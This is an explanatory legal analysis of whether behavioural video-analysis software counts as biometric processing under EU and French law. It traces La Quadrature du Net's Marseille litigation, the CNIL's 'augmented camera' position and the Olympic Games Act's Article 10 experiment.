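# La Quadrature du Net's argument that behavioural video analysis is biometric processing

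## What the software does and what EU law calls biometric data

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that automatically analyses camera footage to detect events, behaviours, objects or people. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argues that this software processes biometric data when it analyses how people look or move, even if it never compares a face with a database. The French government and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, distinguish such software from biometric systems. The distinction matters because EU law sets much stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify people than for ordinary footage.

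La Quadrature du Net has documented the technology since 2019, largely through the Technopolice campaign, and has challenged it in court. Bastien Le Querrec represented the group in an early case, a 2020 filing against the city of Marseille. In May 2026 he was still making the argument as the group's legal officer, by then together with Alexis FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh, a Paris lawyer and group member who often represents it. In their *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report*, the two declare these ties at the outset and draw on the group's own cases. The report is best read as one side's position, written by people who argued it in court.

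### From pixels to an alert

A video is a sequence of still images, each a grid of coloured pixels, with more than two million pixels in a single HD frame. Software has to turn those pixel values into something it can sort. Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a dossier that the group wrote for members of parliament with help from the research engineer Julien Girard, describes how this works. Developers collect a very large number of images, and people label each one according to, for example, whether it shows a person lying down. An optimisation routine then adjusts the model until its errors fall to an acceptable level. For a task this complicated, the developers mostly do not choose which visual features the model relies on, and the model picks up whatever correlates with the labels. If the footage of some offence happens to show many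 people in tracksuits, the model may come to treat a tracksuit as a warning sign.

Once trained, the software typically works in four steps.

1. It finds a person, a bag or a vehicle in a frame and draws a box around it.
2. It links that box to a box in the next frame, so that the two count as one moving object. Position alone can be enough, since a pedestrian barely moves between two frames, but a model can also go by texture, colour or manner of moving.
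3. It compares the object's position or movement with a rule (nobody may cross this line, nobody may stand here for longer than so many minutes) or with a pattern it has learned.
4. If there is a match, it alerts an operator in a control room, who looks at the footage and decides what to do.

Technopolice describes "end-to-end" systems that classify footage directly as suspicious or not suspicious, without being trained on any particular type of behaviour.

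Police forces, towns and shops use this software for different purposes. The dispute centres on event detection, in which the software reports only that something has happened. La Quadrature du Net gives the example of Evitech's Jaguar, which flags frequent stops, movement against the flow, groups, and people who go too slowly or too fast. The technical document for a contract in the town of Vannes requires the software to recognise walking, running, sitting, bending down and crouching.

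Classification by attributes sorts people into categories. For example, an investigator can search one district's camera footage from the past 24 hours for every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers, and the search may return one man or forty.

Re-identification means finding the same person again, in other images or on another camera, without needing a name. La Quadrature du Net explains in its *Note sur l'article 9 de la proposition de loi*, a November 2024 letter to deputies, that the software builds a kind of fingerprint of the person from many features at once: type and colour of clothing, silhouette, height, skin colour and accessories. It then compares fingerprints from two cameras, or from two moments on one camera. The group says the combination of features is unique among all the people filmed. Facial recognition also compares fingerprints, but takes them from the face. Police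 usually compare those with a database of people they already know, so a match can produce a name.

La Quadrature du Net argues that live alerts and later searches of recordings rest on the same automated analysis, and that there is no technical reason to separate them. This seems right about the models, but it does not settle the legal question, which depends on what the resulting data make possible and what the operator wants them for. The second step above is less clear, because a program that follows a walker across one camera's view for ten seconds is already finding the same person again, if only from one frame to the next.

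### Three conditions, and a fourth hurdle

Two EU texts from 2016 matter here. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, governs most processing of personal data. Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs processing by police and similar authorities for criminal-law purposes. Their definitions of biometric data, in Article 4(14) of the GDPR and Article 3(13) of the Directive, are the same. (The 2024 letter cites Article 4(14) of the Directive, which is a slip.)

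Under the definition, biometric data must be personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. They must also result from "specific technical processing", relate to the person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The examples in the text are facial images and fingerprint data.

La Quadrature can meet the first condition fairly easily. It reads "specific technical processing" as any program applied to a video stream to isolate, characterise or segment information about a person in it. Neither text defines the phrase, as Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data*, but recital 51 of the GDPR offers some guidance. Under that recital, a photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when it is processed through special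 technical means that allow unique identification. Raw camera footage is therefore not biometric data, but the analysis software processes that footage further, in a way that seems technical and specific enough to meet the condition.

The group's argument mostly holds on the second condition too. Posture, gait and gesture are behavioural, and height and silhouette are physical. But Technopolice also counts a garment or an accessory as behavioural data, which is a stretch because people can take these off. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, leave clothes and accessories out of biometric categorisation, though they concern a different law. This matters in practice because re-identification relies heavily on clothing. A system that uses height and build as well as clothing still uses physical characteristics,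 but one that looks only for a red jacket arguably does not.

The argument depends mainly on the third condition. Sumer and colleagues' chapter links "allow" to searching for one person among many and "confirm" to checking that someone is who they claim to be. On a narrow reading, then, there is no unique identification until the software matches a person against an earlier record of them. La Quadrature reads the condition more broadly, arguing that the software need only recognise and isolate a particular person, without establishing their civil identity. It bases this on guidelines about video devices from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec go further, writing that "it could be argued" that detecting suspicious activity already amounts to unique identification, because the software must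 isolate individuals from the background.

These last two readings differ greatly. Recognising a woman on a second camera as the one who passed the first requires information that distinguishes her from everybody else. Separating her from the background only requires drawing a box around her, which a program that counts people also does. If the box were enough, nearly all software that detects people individually would meet the third condition.

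La Quadrature du Net also notes that the English versions of both texts use the expression "single out". But the expression appears in the recitals on whether a person is identifiable at all (recital 26 of the GDPR and recital 21 of the Directive), which is the test for personal data. If the same test defined unique identification, the third condition would add almost nothing to the requirement that the data be personal.

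The 2023 dossier also relies on the word "allow". It argues that operators want alerts so that they can act on someone, perhaps by sending an officer to check papers, and that the processing therefore allows later identification even if the software itself identifies nobody. But in that scenario the identity check identifies the person, and the officer uses the data only to know where to go.

Article 9 of the GDPR and Article 10 of the Directive set strict rules for sensitive data, such as data on health, political opinions and religious beliefs. They cover biometric data only when the processing is "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The definition of biometric data depends instead on what the data make possible, so a town could hold data that meet it, because they would let the town recognise a passer-by, and still stay outside the strict rules if it only wanted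 to count the people on the square.

La Quadrature tends to conflate the two tests. Its dossier says the third condition is that the processing must aim to uniquely identify a person, which is closer to Article 9 than to the definition. This makes the definition harder to meet than necessary, although a system that meets the group's version also meets the test in Articles 9 and 10.

Scholars disagree about how far "uniquely identifying" reaches, mostly over whether it covers verifying a claimed identity as well as searching for a person. Sumer and colleagues report that some commentators apply Article 9 to both, and others only to searching. The EDPB applies it to both. Searching and verifying each compare a person with a stored record. Re-identification does too, using a record from another camera or an earlier hour. An alert that somebody has fallen over does not obviously involve such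 a comparison.

The chapter also criticises the purpose test itself. Software can infer emotions or ethnicity from a face or body without identifying anyone, and an operator who collects images for one purpose can later use them for another. These are good reasons for a legislator to extend protection beyond identification, but they are also evidence that the current wording protects less than La Quadrature would like.

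### Which law applies, and what it demands

Whether the GDPR or the Directive applies depends on who processes the data and why. The Directive applies when a competent authority, such as the police, processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime, to carry out criminal penalties, or to protect against threats to public security. Most other processing falls under the GDPR. A supermarket that runs software to spot shoplifters is under the GDPR, while a police force that runs the same software on street cameras to prevent offences is under the Directive.

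The boundary between the GDPR and the Directive is less clear in practice, as FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec illustrate with tax cases. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU found that a tax authority asking a company for taxpayers' data did not appear to be a competent authority, so the GDPR applied. A few months later the Conseil d'État, France's supreme administrative court, held that the Directive covered the tax administration's trawling of websites, because the ultimate aim was to investigate offences. A town that uses one set of cameras for both traffic management and police alerts could face the same difficulty.

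The GDPR and the Directive treat sensitive data differently. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing it, then lists exceptions, including explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. A street camera cannot realistically collect explicit consent from everyone who walks past, so a public operator has to look for a law that supports the public-interest exception. Article 10 of the Directive has no general prohibition. It permits processing only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards, and only in three situations: EU or national law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Strict necessity is a more demanding standard than the ordinary necessity that applies to other personal data, and the French text uses the even stronger-sounding *nécessité absolue*.

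France's Data Protection Act of 1978, as amended, carries over these rules. Article 6 reproduces the list of sensitive data, including the words about identifying a person uniquely. Article 88 reproduces the Directive's strict necessity rule and its three situations. Article 2 adopts the GDPR's definition of biometric data. The argument over unique identification is therefore about EU law, even when a French court hears it.

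### The AI Act's shorter definition

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, defines biometric data separately in Article 3(34). Its definition repeats the first two conditions and the examples but leaves out the requirement about unique identification. Under this definition, a system that infers emotions from body posture handles biometric data even if it could not recognise the person again.

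The omission was deliberate. The European Commission's 2021 proposal copied the GDPR definition, but the Council, where the member states' governments sit, removed the words on unique identification in late 2022. Parliament preferred to keep the GDPR definition and add a separate category of "biometrics-based data", but the final text follows the Council's wording. Kindt (2025), in *EU biometric data regulation*, explains that the new definition was meant for particular kinds of system, such as those that recognise emotions or categorise people by their bodies.

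In January 2023, Technopolice cited the Council's and Parliament's drafts as moves to end a sterile debate about how far the GDPR definition reached. The drafts can equally support the other side. If legislators had to delete the words on unique identification, or create a new category, to cover data that do not identify anyone, then the GDPR definition, which still has those words, presumably does not cover such data.

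The AI Act does not indirectly widen the GDPR either. According to *Recital 14*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, the Act's notion of biometric data "should be interpreted in light of" the definitions in the GDPR and the Directive. The older texts therefore inform the reading of the newer one, not the reverse. This wording is looser than the 2021 draft, which called for an interpretation consistent with the GDPR, and a recital does not bind in the way an article does. The Act's definition also drops a condition found in the texts the recital refers to, which creates some tension, and Sumer and colleagues expect confusion. The position on data protection is clearer, as Kindt and the European Commission both hold that the GDPR definition continues to govern the processing of personal data, alongside the AI Act.

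*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the European Commission's guidelines are non-binding. One example in the guidelines bears directly on La Quadrature's reading. The Commission treats a system that singles people out by a scar under the right eye, or by a tattoo on the hand, as biometric categorisation. A few paragraphs earlier, it describes categorisation as "not about identifying an individual".

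## The Marseille contract: the argument step by step

La Quadrature du Net set out its argument in detail in a case against the city of Marseille. On 2 November 2018, the city signed a contract with the company SNEF Service Tertiaire for what it called "intelligent video protection". Marseille had around 1,500 street cameras, more than its operators could watch, and wanted software to alert them when something happened on a feed nobody was watching.

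The contract had a firm part, which the city had committed to, and an optional part, which it could confirm later. La Quadrature du Net's August 2023 appeal, *Requête d'appel*, describes what the software would have to analyse for each function in the city's technical specification.

| Function | Part of the contract | What the software looks for, according to La Quadrature |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | Firm | A body drawing near a wall or handling a spray can |
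| Destruction of street furniture | Firm | A body striking blows |
| Entering or standing in a zone | Firm | A person's position or direction |
| Person on the ground | Firm | A particular position of the body |
| Searching for an individual | Firm | Features such as black hair, small stature, a green coat or a fast walk |
| Fights and assaults | Optional | A type of movement, or several silhouettes interacting |
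| Loitering | Optional | Someone standing still, or moving in a certain direction or at a certain pace |
| Retracing a person's route across several cameras | Optional | The same features as in the search for an individual |

The specification also covers abandoned objects, dumped rubbish and crowd density. An operator can search for a person using a description, an avatar or a photograph.

### Getting the contract before a court

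The group first struggled to find a decision it could challenge. In January 2020 it went to the Marseille administrative court with the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, after the magazine Télérama reported that the system was about to go live. On 7 February a judge held that a press article alone does not prove that the city took any decision, according to the court's case-law newsletter, *Lettre jurisprudence 4* (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). The court rejected a second request for suspension on 11 March and the application for annulment on 14 May.

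In July 2020 the group wrote to the city asking it to end the contract. The city did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal, and in December the group asked the court to end it instead. This got the case to a full hearing but limited what the group could argue, because someone who is not a party to a public contract can raise only a few kinds of argument against it.

By then the city had announced a moratorium. It told the court in a filing that it had suspended the design work in September 2020 and that only about fifty fixed cameras were running, as a test. *La ville de Marseille développe la vidéosurveillance intelligente malgré son moratoire*, an article on the local news site Marsactu, points out that the same filing also described the software as being installed.

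### From the first frame to the police stop

La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* (2022), a reply to the city's defence, applies the three conditions in the Directive's definition of biometric data. It argues that the processing is technical and specific because the city adds it to ordinary filming for a precise aim. It relies on the kinds of analysis in the table for the second condition, physical or behavioural characteristics. The city had accepted that detecting a person on the ground involves the position of a body.

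The group gives two arguments that the software uniquely identifies people. The first is that, to detect behaviour that lasts or repeats, the software has to recognise the same person from one image to the next. The second is that the city wants alerts so that officers can fine people, warn them or move them on, and an officer can only do that after picking the right person out from everyone else in the street. The group gives the example of graffiti, which would go roughly as follows.

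1. A man walks up to a wall. The software finds him in a frame and draws a box around him.
2. It links that box to the boxes in the next frames, since a single image of a raised arm does not show that anyone is drawing. The group says the software does this by giving him a "unique identity", which is a digital fingerprint of one or more of his characteristics.
3. His movements match the pattern for graffiti, so the software alerts an operator and outlines him on the monitor. The group says it uses the fingerprint again over the following minutes.
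4. The operator checks the footage, turns other cameras towards him if necessary, and a patrol receives a description: a man of about thirty with a black hood and red shoes.
5. An officer recognises him from the description and fines him. Nobody needed his name to find him.

The group argues that the software uniquely identifies the man in steps 2 and 3, and that the description in step 4 lets the officer do the same in step 5.

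The city denied that the system involved any biometric data. In its view, unique identification means establishing someone's identity or civil status, which the software did not do. It also argued that the software only assisted the municipal police, who still watched the footage and decided what it showed. La Quadrature answered that neither the missing name nor the human operator makes any difference.

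The recognition route assumes a lot about how the software works. Step 2 requires continuity, but the position of the box may be enough for that, without a fingerprint. The group could not check, because the city did not answer its February 2022 request for the names and manuals of the programs. Its appeal says only that the system "very certainly" uses machine learning. Its description of the fingerprint is therefore an inference from the contract. That inference seems safe for retracing someone's route, which requires the software to match people by appearance, but much less safe for graffiti.

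The targeted-action route has a different gap, at step 4. The group writes that the software "and/or" the operators send the description to the patrol. If an operator describes the man over the radio, the description comes from a person watching ordinary footage, and the software has supplied only a time and a place. The group is tentative here too, writing in the appeal that identification follows from how the software works and "probably" also from the information in the alert.

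The description is also a problem for La Quadrature du Net's argument. The man's sex and approximate age are physical characteristics, but thousands of people in Marseille share them. The officer can find him because of his black hood and red shoes, which are not characteristics of his body. The group avoids this problem only by counting clothes as behavioural data, and gives a green coat as one example.

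Zone alerts are doubtful for a similar reason. Anyone standing behind the line can trigger one, and the operator learns nothing from it about how that person looks or moves.

### What the EDPB guidelines support

The group's main authority on unique identification is the EDPB's Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices. The guidelines interpret the GDPR, while the group was arguing under the Directive, but this should not matter because the definitions are identical.

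Paragraph 74 requires a measurement of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Paragraph 76 combines the definition of biometric data with the purpose test in Article 9, so the purpose of the processing must be to identify a person uniquely.

Paragraph 82 helps La Quadrature most. The EDPB considers the purpose to be unique identification if an operator wants to detect someone who comes back into the monitored area or enters another one. Its example is a system that uses physical characteristics to detect and follow specific visitors to a shopping centre. Nobody in that example needs to know the visitors' names, so the city's argument about civil identity looks wrong.

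Two paragraphs earlier, the EDPB takes the opposite view of classification, saying that processing meant to distinguish one category of people from another, without uniquely identifying anyone, falls outside Article 9. Its example is a shopkeeper who adapts advertisements to customers' sex and age. Article 9 does not apply if the system only detects physical characteristics to classify people and creates no biometric templates (stored sets of key features, such as measurements of a face) for unique identification. The group's appeal quotes paragraph 82 at length but leaves out paragraph 80. Its quotation also omits a parenthetical remark that operators mostly keep biometric data as templates.

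The shopkeeper example is especially awkward for the targeted-action route. The shopkeeper also acts on the individual in front of the camera, by choosing an advertisement for them, yet the EDPB treats this as classification. A fine is far more serious than an advertisement, which is a good reason to want stronger protection against it, but that does not change what the software has measured.

The guidelines apply differently to different functions in the Marseille contract. Retracing a route across several cameras is very close to the shopping-centre example. So is searching from a photograph, at least if the software compares bodies or faces. A broad search for everyone with black hair is closer to classification, even if it returns only one man. Alerts about a person on the ground or in a forbidden zone also look like classification, though more of situations than of people.

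Graffiti and loitering are harder cases because the software may have to follow someone for a while within one camera's view. Even a brief track may still be a biometric template. In the example at paragraph 83, a shop uses facial recognition to tailor advertising. The EDPB counts the shop's temporary templates as biometric data processed for unique identification, even if the shop deletes them as fast as it can.

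The contents of the track matter more. If the software follows the man at the wall only by the position of his box, it has measured none of his characteristics and there is no template. If it stores his build and gait so that it can find him again after a bus has passed in front of him, it is comparing him with an earlier record of himself, and that record is much more like a template. The city could still reply that it does this to work out what he is doing, not to identify him. This reply has some force because the purpose counts under paragraph 76.

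Loitering is probably the group's best example among the behaviours. Software meant to detect a man who keeps returning to the same square has to recognise him each time, and paragraph 82 covers people who re-enter the monitored area. Software that only times how long someone stays in view does not have to recognise people when they return.

None of this supports the group's broadest claim, that unique identification means being able to "individualise" a person within a group or the filmed environment. That is close to singling out, the GDPR's test for personal data. In 2020, in a case La Quadrature had brought, the Conseil d'État held that blurring drone footage is processing of personal data. Software that blurs people has to isolate them in the image first. If isolating them counted as unique identification, a tool designed to hide people's identities would also meet the third condition.

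The group also claims support from the Défenseur des droits, France's public rights ombudsman. The group's *Mémoire en réplique* (2023), filed in December 2022, cites an opinion survey the ombudsman published that October. The survey groups "intelligent" video with technologies that evaluate people, and the filing concludes that Marseille's system carries out "biometric categorisation". But the passage it quotes first gives the data protection definition, including unique identification, and then explains that the survey uses the term biometric technologies in a broad sense, which covers more than the legal definition.

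### The fallback: sensitive data anyway

The December 2022 filing added a second argument in case the court rejected the first. The group said that even if the data were not biometric, they were sensitive because they could reveal people's ethnic origin, health, political opinions, religion, union membership or sexual orientation. These categories do not require unique identification, so the second argument avoids the weakest part of the first.

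La Quadrature du Net relies on the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 1 August 2022 in case C-184/20, which concerned declarations of interests that a Lithuanian ethics commission published online. Readers could infer a declarant's sexual orientation from the name of the declarant's partner, and the Court held that data which reveal such information indirectly are also sensitive. La Quadrature du Net takes this to cover any data that could reveal sensitive information when combined with other data, whether or not the operator combines them.

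The group's examples for the search function are clothes that show a political affiliation and a gait that suggests a health problem. Its examples for route retracing are visits to a union office or an LGBT bar, and meetings with a politician. The route examples are much stronger. Knowing that someone has black hair and a green coat reveals very little, but a record of where one person went over a whole day can reveal a good deal about their life, and that record does not exist until the software assembles it.

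The group's reading is hard to limit, because under it almost every street camera would process sensitive data, with or without software. An ordinary camera outside a church films people going to worship, and somebody could combine that footage with other information. The EDPB guidelines state that filming a church does not in itself fall under Article 9, although footage of identifiable strikers does if someone could deduce their political opinions from it. The guidelines predate the Court's judgment, which may have changed this position. The inference in the Lithuanian case was also much more direct, since it required only a partner's name. On a narrower reading, an alert that someone has collapsed in the street might count as health data, though the group does not argue this.

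If either argument succeeded, the city would have to show strict necessity. La Quadrature argues in its appeal that the city could not do so, because it described the system's purpose only as "help" for its operators. In case C-205/21, decided in January 2023, the Court required authorities to define the purposes of processing sensitive data precisely enough to assess whether the processing is strictly necessary.

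La Quadrature du Net also argued that, regardless of either classification, the city had no legal basis for analysing the footage. It cited the CNIL's view that French law on street cameras covers only ordinary cameras. The city relied on the GDPR's public-interest ground and on Article 60-1 of the code of criminal procedure, under which investigators can demand information. The group replied that this article allows a town to hand over footage, but not to search it.

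### What the judges decided

No judge in the known decisions ruled on whether the system processed biometric data. In its appeal, the group suggests otherwise, stating that the interim judge had noted biometric analysis capable of identifying people in the March 2020 order, but it quotes only part of the sentence. In full, the sentence in the Tribunal administratif de Marseille's *Ordonnance du 11 mars 2020* (2020) holds that nothing in the file showed facial recognition and biometric analysis distinct from the systems the city had begun to set up in 2015. The order's other references to biometric data only summarise the associations' claims.

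The judge dismissed the request as inadmissible because she found no new decision, separate from the 2018 contract, that the associations could challenge. She did not examine how the software worked, so the sentence is not a finding for the city either.

In the main judgment, *Jugement du 2 juin 2023* (2023), the Tribunal administratif de Marseille explained that an outsider can ask a court to end a public contract on three grounds: legislation obliges the authority to end it, the contract has a defect so serious that judges must raise it themselves, or continuing it is manifestly contrary to the general interest. The court rejected the claim that the city had handed police powers to a private company, because municipal operators still watched the footage.

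The Tribunal administratif de Marseille assumed for the sake of argument that the data processing was excessive, but still found that the general interest did not require ending the contract. The city had suspended the work and never confirmed the optional part, so the functions for detecting fights and loitering and for retracing routes had not been implemented. The fifty or so test cameras were not connected to the main network, and the system deleted their footage within ten days. The court dismissed the remaining arguments, including the biometric one, in a single sentence, because someone outside the contract could not rely on them in this kind of case.

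The group appealed on 3 August 2023. It argued that the contract was not suspended, since fifty cameras were filming the street under it, and that the court had overlooked the sensitive-data argument. It also tried to bring the biometric question back under the second ground, by arguing that if the contract was for something unlawful, the judges should have raised that themselves.

No ruling on the appeal seems to be readily available, though the court has probably dealt with it by now. The Cour administrative d'appel de Marseille's *Bilan 2024 activité juridictionnelle de la Cour* gives an average time to judgment of just over ten months, and only 2.1% of pending cases were more than two years old.

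## The Olympic Games Act: the contrary view of the government and the CNIL

The Marseille courts did not decide whether event detection is biometric processing, but the question soon came up again at national level. Article 10 of the Olympic Games Act of 19 May 2023 authorised an experiment with algorithmic video surveillance at large events but banned the use of biometric data. If La Quadrature is right that this software processes biometric data, Article 10 forbids much of what it authorises. The CNIL had already distinguished this kind of software from biometric technology before the bill existed.

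### The CNIL's line between "augmented" and biometric cameras

In early 2022 the CNIL consulted on a draft position on "augmented" cameras, its term for algorithmic video surveillance. The consultation excluded facial recognition, and the CNIL published its final position that July. Its later legal summary, *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), distinguishes these cameras from biometric recognition devices, which process physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics in order to identify or authenticate a person uniquely. Augmented cameras detect shapes or objects, or analyse movements, and come under different rules.

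This test depends on purpose. The CNIL cites Article 4(14) and Article 9 of the GDPR together, and so merges the definition of biometric data with the purpose test. La Quadrature does much the same but reaches the opposite result. If an operator did not intend to recognise anyone, the CNIL would presumably call its system an augmented camera, even where the data might meet the definition of biometric data.

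FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec report that in its 2022 position the CNIL warned that augmented cameras could involve large-scale processing, in some cases of sensitive data, and create a feeling of widespread surveillance in places where people demonstrate, worship and move about. According to the trade site ActuIA, it also asked public authorities to limit the cameras to the most legitimate uses, because too many cameras would change people's relationship to public space.

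The CNIL also concluded that police uses need a specific statute, since the French constitution leaves the fundamental guarantees for civil liberties to parliament. Without one, a town may not even run software on its street cameras to detect illegally dumped rubbish. The CNIL adds that the GDPR lets people object to the processing of their data, but a street camera cannot ignore someone who has objected in advance, so some legal text has to set that right aside. The main exception is statistics. A metro operator may count passengers to tell travellers which trains are emptier, provided the results are anonymous and the processing does not lead directly to an operational decision.

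La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022), its reply to the consultation, applied the three-condition argument to every use in the CNIL's draft. The group concluded that all such systems that film people are biometric, even those that only produce statistics. It reasoned that, to count how often a behaviour occurs, software has to recognise each person who behaves that way. The CNIL's view is more convincing for crowding on a platform, because counting heads in one image requires no recognition. The group's argument is stronger when an operator wants to know how many different people passed in an hour, since the software then has to avoid counting anyone twice.

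The reply is also stronger on following people. According to La Quadrature du Net, the uses covered by the CNIL's draft for consultation included following a person down the street across several cameras. Like route retracing in Marseille, this is very close to the EDPB's shopping-centre example. If the CNIL meant to class this use as augmented video rather than biometric processing, it drew the line between them in the wrong place.

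The group also objected on political grounds, fearing that a separate category would make event detection look milder than facial recognition and help it spread. It wanted no new law, arguing that the strict necessity rule for police already prohibited these systems and that the CNIL's plan to set conditions according to risk would weaken this protection. The CNIL thought that towns were adopting the systems without coherence and that someone had to assess the need for them at a more general level. In April 2023, nine months after the CNIL's final position, Parliament passed a specific statute authorising the software.

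### The government's case for Article 10

Article 10 allowed software to analyse footage from public cameras and drones in real time until 31 March 2025, and a later law extended the experiment to the end of 2027. The article covered sports, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, as well as the surrounding area and public transport. The police, the gendarmerie, municipal police, fire and rescue services, and the security staff of the rail operator SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP could use the software. They needed an authorisation from the prefect (the State's local representative), which lasted up to a month and could be renewed.

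Paragraph IV bars the software from using a biometric identification system or facial recognition. Separately, the software may "not process any biometric data", in the translation by FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec. It also may not link automatically to other systems that process personal data, and an alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution.

In its impact assessment, the government relied heavily on the absence of facial recognition, which it claimed "ensures anonymity in public spaces". Supporters also argued that the software makes up for human shortcomings in the control room, according to the national human rights commission's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (CNCDH, 2024). In committee at the Assemblée nationale, the bill's rapporteur, Guillaume Vuilletet, argued that a neighbouring article strengthened data protection by bringing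 public video surveillance under the GDPR and the Data Protection Act.

The strongest version of the government's case goes further than the impact assessment. The software looks for situations, and in several of them the identity of the people involved doesn't matter. Staff can close the entrance to an overcrowded platform, or send first-aiders to a man who has collapsed, without singling anyone out for a fine. La Quadrature based its argument about targeted action on cases like graffiti, but Article 10 excludes threats that affect only property. The alert is allowed to report only the event, and the software cannot check anything against a police file. On this description, the system produces nothing that would let anyone recognise the man a week later, so it is hard to see how its data "allow or confirm" his unique identification.

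This is a good argument, but it works better for a collapsed man than for someone who walks into a forbidden zone, because officers may well want to find and stop that person. The claim about anonymity is also wrong as stated. Footage of recognisable people is personal data with or without facial recognition, which is why Vuilletet could speak of applying the GDPR to it. Ruling out facial recognition satisfies only one of the three prohibitions. Parliament would hardly have needed a separate ban on biometric data if only faces could produce such data.

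FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec also criticise the impact assessment for failing to consider less intrusive ways of achieving the same aim, a step the CNIL had asked for in 2022.

The CNIL adopted its opinion on the bill on 8 December 2022. It had reservations, according to *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023), published on the government's information site Vie publique. It gave a second opinion, on the draft decree, in June 2023. Despite its reservations, it continued to classify the processing as non-biometric. Its November 2024 summary lists the events that the software may detect alongside the ban on biometric data, without suggesting that the two conflict.

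### What the Conseil constitutionnel decided

More than sixty deputies challenged the Act before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews whether French statutes comply with the constitution. They argued, among other things, that detecting certain events would necessarily involve biometric data, which the Act itself prohibited. La Quadrature du Net (2023) published a submission to the court in which five associations, including the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, also addressed Article 10.

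In paragraph 42 of its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel used the EU definition of biometric data but left out the words on specific technical processing. It then held that the government, when it drew up the list of events by decree, had to make sure that software could detect them without such data.

The definition the court chose makes the ban in paragraph IV wider than the CNIL's category of biometric devices. It contains no purpose test, so software that holds data that would allow unique identification breaches the ban even if the operator never meant to identify anyone. This helps La Quadrature, but the group still has to show that the data would allow unique identification.

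The court upheld all of Article 10 on the sole formal condition that a prefect end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply. The instruction on biometric data was part of the court's reasoning, not a formal condition. The court had been stricter in January 2022, when it approved a law on police drones only on condition that the law's ban on facial recognition aboard the drones be read as also covering separate software that analyses their images.

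The court expressed more concern about privacy in general than the impact assessment did. It found that algorithmic analysis greatly increases the amount and precision of the information that can be extracted from footage, and therefore requires particular safeguards. The official commentary, Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), states that the analysis intensifies the interference with privacy even when the cameras were already lawful. The court thus accepted La Quadrature's long-standing argument that the software adds an intrusion of its own, but it did not call the data biometric.

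The decision leaves the main dispute open because the court did not explain whether unique identification requires a name, a match with an earlier record, or only the ability to tell one person from the others in view. The court also could not rule on the events the software would detect, because the decree specifying them did not exist yet. It assumed that software could detect at least some suitable events without biometric data, but gave no example.

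The Conseil constitutionnel also did not test Article 10 against the Directive. In paragraph 24, which concerns another article of the Act, it rejected an argument from EU law on the ground that it does not review statutes against international agreements. Other courts can test Article 10 against the Directive.

The court expected parliament to review the experiment before making it permanent. Parliament would have to draw on an evaluation and weigh the software's effectiveness against the intrusion on privacy, and the court could then re-examine whether the scheme was constitutional. That evaluation would measure how often the software is right, which has little bearing on whether it processes biometric data, such as a record of someone's build or gait.

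### The eight events

The government published the list in a decree of 28 August 2023. Detecting any of the eight events meets the condition of specific technical processing wherever people are in the picture, because the software does more than film them. Whether the other two conditions are met depends on the event.

| Event | Does the software analyse a person's physical or behavioural characteristics? | Does it have to identify anyone uniquely? |
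|---|---|---|
| Abandoned object | Not if it looks only at the object | Not unless it follows the person who left the object |
| Presence or use of a weapon | Presence: no, a weapon is an object. Use: probably, if it analyses a gesture | No |
| Person or vehicle going the wrong way | Arguably, since walking in a certain direction is behaviour | No, following a position is enough |
| Person or vehicle entering or standing in a prohibited or sensitive zone | Doubtful, since position alone can trigger the alert | Not unless it has to recognise people who return |
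| Person on the ground | Yes, posture | No |
| Crowd movement | Mostly those of a group, not of one person | No |
| Too many people in one place | Barely, since it only has to count or estimate | No |
| Fire | No | No |

FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec write that at least six of the events directly imply capturing and analysing people's bodies. They do not name the six, but presumably leave out fires and abandoned objects. The count is fair if the software only has to find people in the image, but too high if it has to measure something about an individual's body or behaviour. A person on the ground clearly meets this stricter test, and using a weapon and walking the wrong way probably do. Standing in a forbidden zone is a weaker case, and counting a crowd is weaker still.

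Analysing a body meets only the second condition. A program can establish that somebody is lying down from the angle of the torso, but that angle is the same for thousands of people, so it reveals almost nothing about who the person is.

On this point, the May 2026 report says only that "it could be argued". It adds that any analysis of individuals counts as biometric "provided that the aim is to identify and distinguish them". This condition weakens the report's argument considerably, because staff who want to know whether a platform is overcrowded have no such aim.

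Their conclusions are firmer than this reasoning supports. They find that paragraph IV "likely contradicts" EU law, and that the Conseil constitutionnel's instruction "seems almost impossible to implement". The first conclusion is also oddly worded, since EU law does not stop France from banning biometric data in an experiment. If the software does process such data, the problem is that it breaches the ban.

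The abandoned object may be the most awkward event for the government, though it is probably not one of the six. A bag is abandoned only if its owner has gone. Software can detect this by waiting until the bag has stayed still for some time with nobody near it, which doesn't involve anyone's characteristics. It can also link the bag to the person who put it down and check whether that person walks away. People in a busy station constantly block each other from view, so with this method the software might have to store the owner's build or gait to find them again. Storing such details would also make the Marseille graffiti function look biometric.

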